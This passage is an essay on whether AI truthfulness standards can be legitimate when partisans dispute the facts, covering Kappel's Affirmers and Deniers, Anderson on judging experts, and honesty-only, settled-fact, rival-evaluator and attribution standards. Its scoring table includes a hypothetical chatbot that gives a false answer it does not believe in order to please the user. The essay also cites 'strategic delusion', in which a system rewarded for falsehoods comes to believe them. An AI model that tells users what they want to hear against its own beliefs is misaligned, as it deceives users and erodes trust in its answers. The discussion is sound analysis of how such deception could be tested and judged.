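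A standard can be legitimate without everyone being able to tell. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, imagines a conscript who searches diligently for evidence that his country's war is just and finds none, because only its leaders know the reasons that make it just. Brinkmann argues that legitimacy can be hidden from the people subject to it, partly because injustice can destroy legitimacy and can itself be hidden. If officials secretly rigged an answer key, the standard would be illegitimate even if people trusted it. By the same reasoning, an honest standard might be legitimate even if half the country suspected it was rigged.

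The demand that grounds be acceptable to everyone may also fail its own test, since some apparently reasonable people reject it. Its supporters can answer that it is a principle for judging power and does not itself coerce anyone.

Someone who cares only about results still has a practical reason to want partisans' acceptance, because a standard that one party considers rigged may not survive that party's next election victory, and it would then produce no good results. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as public recognition that power is exercised rightfully, which is close to perceived legitimacy, and recommends public reasons and a real chance to contest decisions.

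### Rejecting a verdict and rejecting a judge

The argument's third step is about what partisans actually reject, but the principle behind it is about what reasonable people could accept. To connect the two, a critic has to show that at least some objectors are reasonable, and that they object to how the judge decides as well as to its decisions. Polls don't establish this. Many Republicans think fact-checkers favour one side, yet most have also supported labels based on fact-checkers' ratings.

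*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts Rawls's view that the effects of institutions inevitably help some outlooks more than others. So even on Rawls's terms, a partisan can't reject an answer key merely because it contradicts her party more often than others. She has a better complaint if the makers chose questions to embarrass her party or refused to consider her evidence.

Kappel asks what legitimacy would require when the objectors are reasonable and the dispute is purely factual. He imagines two camps, the Affirmers and the Deniers, who share the same values and would agree on a policy if they agreed about a single fact. They have exchanged evidence for years without reaching agreement. Each has an explanation of how the other can seem rational and still be wrong.

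Kappel sets five requirements for a legitimate decision. People must be able to think it legitimate but mistaken. At least one such decision must be available, and both camps must be able to agree on which it is. The features that make it legitimate must also make it more likely to be correct, and it must give even the losers some reason to comply. He considers eight possible grounds for the decision and finds that each can fail.

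| Ground for the decision | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The truth | The camps disagree about what is true, and a legitimate decision could never be mistaken |
| The fully rational belief | Each camp thinks its own belief is the rational one |
| Any reasonable belief | Both beliefs may be reasonable, which settles nothing |
| The highest-ranked option common to both camps | The camps may rank the only two options in opposite orders |
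| Only the beliefs both camps share | The decision ignores the disputed fact and may be disastrous |
| A majority vote | The majority may be misinformed, and the losers will think it is |
| Expert opinion | The camps recognise different experts |
| Elected politicians' opinion | It may have little to do with the truth |

The makers of an answer key face the same choice whenever they decide what to count as correct. If they decide by majority vote, the result depends on how likely the voters are to be right, which the camps also dispute. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. The Deniers will accept the vote only if they think each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and after losing they will probably conclude the opposite.

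Kappel does not conclude that every decision based on disputed facts is illegitimate. He suggests that different grounds might suit different disputes, or that people might settle for whichever ground comes closest to meeting the requirements. Experts can settle a question when both camps recognise the same experts, as they probably do for most questions in an ordinary truthfulness evaluation.

### How lay people can judge experts

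Kappel assumes that neither camp has made a mistake in forming its beliefs. Anderson (2011) is less forgiving, arguing in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that people who can't assess the science can still assess the scientists, using a secondary school education and a web search.

Laypeople can check a speaker's expertise, which may range from no training to leadership in the field. They can look for signs of dishonesty, such as funding from an interested company or quotations taken out of context. They can also check whether the speaker answers critics. In one of Anderson's examples, a man says there are no fossils of animals midway between two species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he hasn't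 answered the palaeontologist.

The last step is to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson tried this for global warming in 2010, starting from Wikipedia. She found a survey in which 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. A review of research papers had found none that rejected that view. Dissenters mostly avoided scientific journals and repeated claims that others had already answered.

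Many Americans were still unconvinced. One reason Anderson gives is that people decide who counts as an expert partly by whether his conclusions suit their values. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people read about authors with strong academic credentials. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian, communal values considered him a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical, individualist values. When he called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86%.

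If Anderson is right, many people who reject the climate consensus have ignored evidence they could easily have found, so they don't meet Kappel's definition of a reasonable believer. Their objections would then give a standard's makers little reason to drop the question. But her method won't persuade someone who already distrusts Wikipedia, and it works less well for economics. When the philosopher Michael Fuerstein pointed out that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up jargon and no clear report of a consensus, Anderson replied that knowledgeable citizens had failed to inform the public. She may be right, but until they do, a partisan who rejects an answer key on tax cuts has a much better case than one who rejects an answer key on climate change.

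The argument from disagreement is therefore strongest against a legal rule that punishes answers to questions on which informed people still disagree. It is weak against an optional certificate or a rule limited to facts that anyone who checks can confirm.

### Four narrower standards

Someone who finds the argument persuasive could still defend a standard that requires less of its judges. For example, three chatbots might be asked about the main cause of recent global warming. The first sincerely attributes the warming to natural cycles. The second gives the same answer to please a user, although it believes that human activity is the main cause. The third sincerely attributes the warming to human activity. None of them mentions who holds which view.

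| Standard | "Natural cycles", sincerely | "Natural cycles", to please the user | "Human activity", sincerely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Settled facts only, if scientists decide what is settled | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Settled facts only, if both parties must agree | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Several rival evaluators | Depends on the evaluator | Depends on the evaluator | Depends on the evaluator |
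| Contested claims need attribution | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A test of honesty alone, like MASK, can detect a lie without an answer key, so Affirmers and Deniers could both accept its result. Both also have reason to object to a chatbot that tells each user what he wants to hear.

The drawback is that a chatbot trained on bad sources can pass an honesty test while misleading millions of people, because it believes what it says. Evans and colleagues also describe "strategic delusion", in which a system that is rewarded for saying something false and penalized for saying what it doesn't believe may come to believe the falsehood. A company could induce such beliefs on purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that researchers sometimes can't tell what, if anything, a model considers true, and honesty then has no testable meaning. Evans and colleagues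 conclude that tests of honesty should supplement a truthfulness standard but not replace it.

If the standard covered only settled facts, judges would avoid most political fights, but people would then fight over which facts are settled. If both parties must agree that a fact is settled, each has a veto, as with Community Notes, and an industry can exploit that veto by paying people to spread doubt. Anderson cites polls in which just under half of each party believed in 1998 that global warming was happening. By 2008, 76% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans did. A rule that excluded questions on which the parties disagree would have dropped this one while scientists were becoming more certain of the answer.

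Evans and colleagues prefer to count a question as settled when the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly agree. That keeps the climate question in the answer key, but the Deniers will ask who chose the investigators. The makers have more reason to hold back when the disagreement is about values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that the rational response to such disagreement is to be uncertain what is right. Public disagreement about a fact isn't a comparable reason for doubt when the people who have studied it agree.

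**Several rival evaluators.** *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) suggests that a market of AI systems can come closer to neutrality than any one system in it, and the same might be true of evaluators. With several evaluators, no official could control the definition of truth by capturing one of them. Evans and colleagues see this advantage, but note that having more evaluators also creates more chances for somebody to capture one.

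Partisans would also tend to choose judges who share their views, as most did when researchers let them pick a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot. A company whose chatbot blamed natural cycles could look for an evaluator that agreed, then advertise the certificate to people who already thought so. Requiring a pass from every evaluator would prevent this but give each of them a veto. Certificates could differ by what they cover rather than by political side. Evans and colleagues mention a strict certificate for systems that mostly avoid controversy and a weaker one for systems that discuss it with suitable caveats.

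**Attribution.** The last standard would require a chatbot to state who holds a contested view and how widely experts share it. All three chatbots fail because their answers include neither. A chatbot could pass by reporting that nearly all climate scientists blame human activity and that some politicians disagree. The judge would then have to check who believes what, which is usually easier than checking the science. The judge would still need to be careful, because the survey that Anderson cites found 97% agreement that human activity is a significant contributor, and a chatbot that cited it as agreement that human activity is the main cause would be overstating the result.

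Attribution appeals to people who want different things from AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, but some wanted to hear from all sides and others wanted the consensus of experts. A single answer can offer both, but it will be longer.

It can also create false balance. Anderson describes research in which nearly 60% of climate articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether warming was happening or what caused it, compared with 9% in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland. People who read "balanced" reports were less likely to believe in global warming, apparently because they concluded that scientists were divided. A standard could reduce this effect by requiring chatbots to say what proportion of scientists hold each view, as well as naming who holds it. The Deniers might reject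 the proportions too, since Kahan and his colleagues found that people's values also affect what they think most scientists believe.
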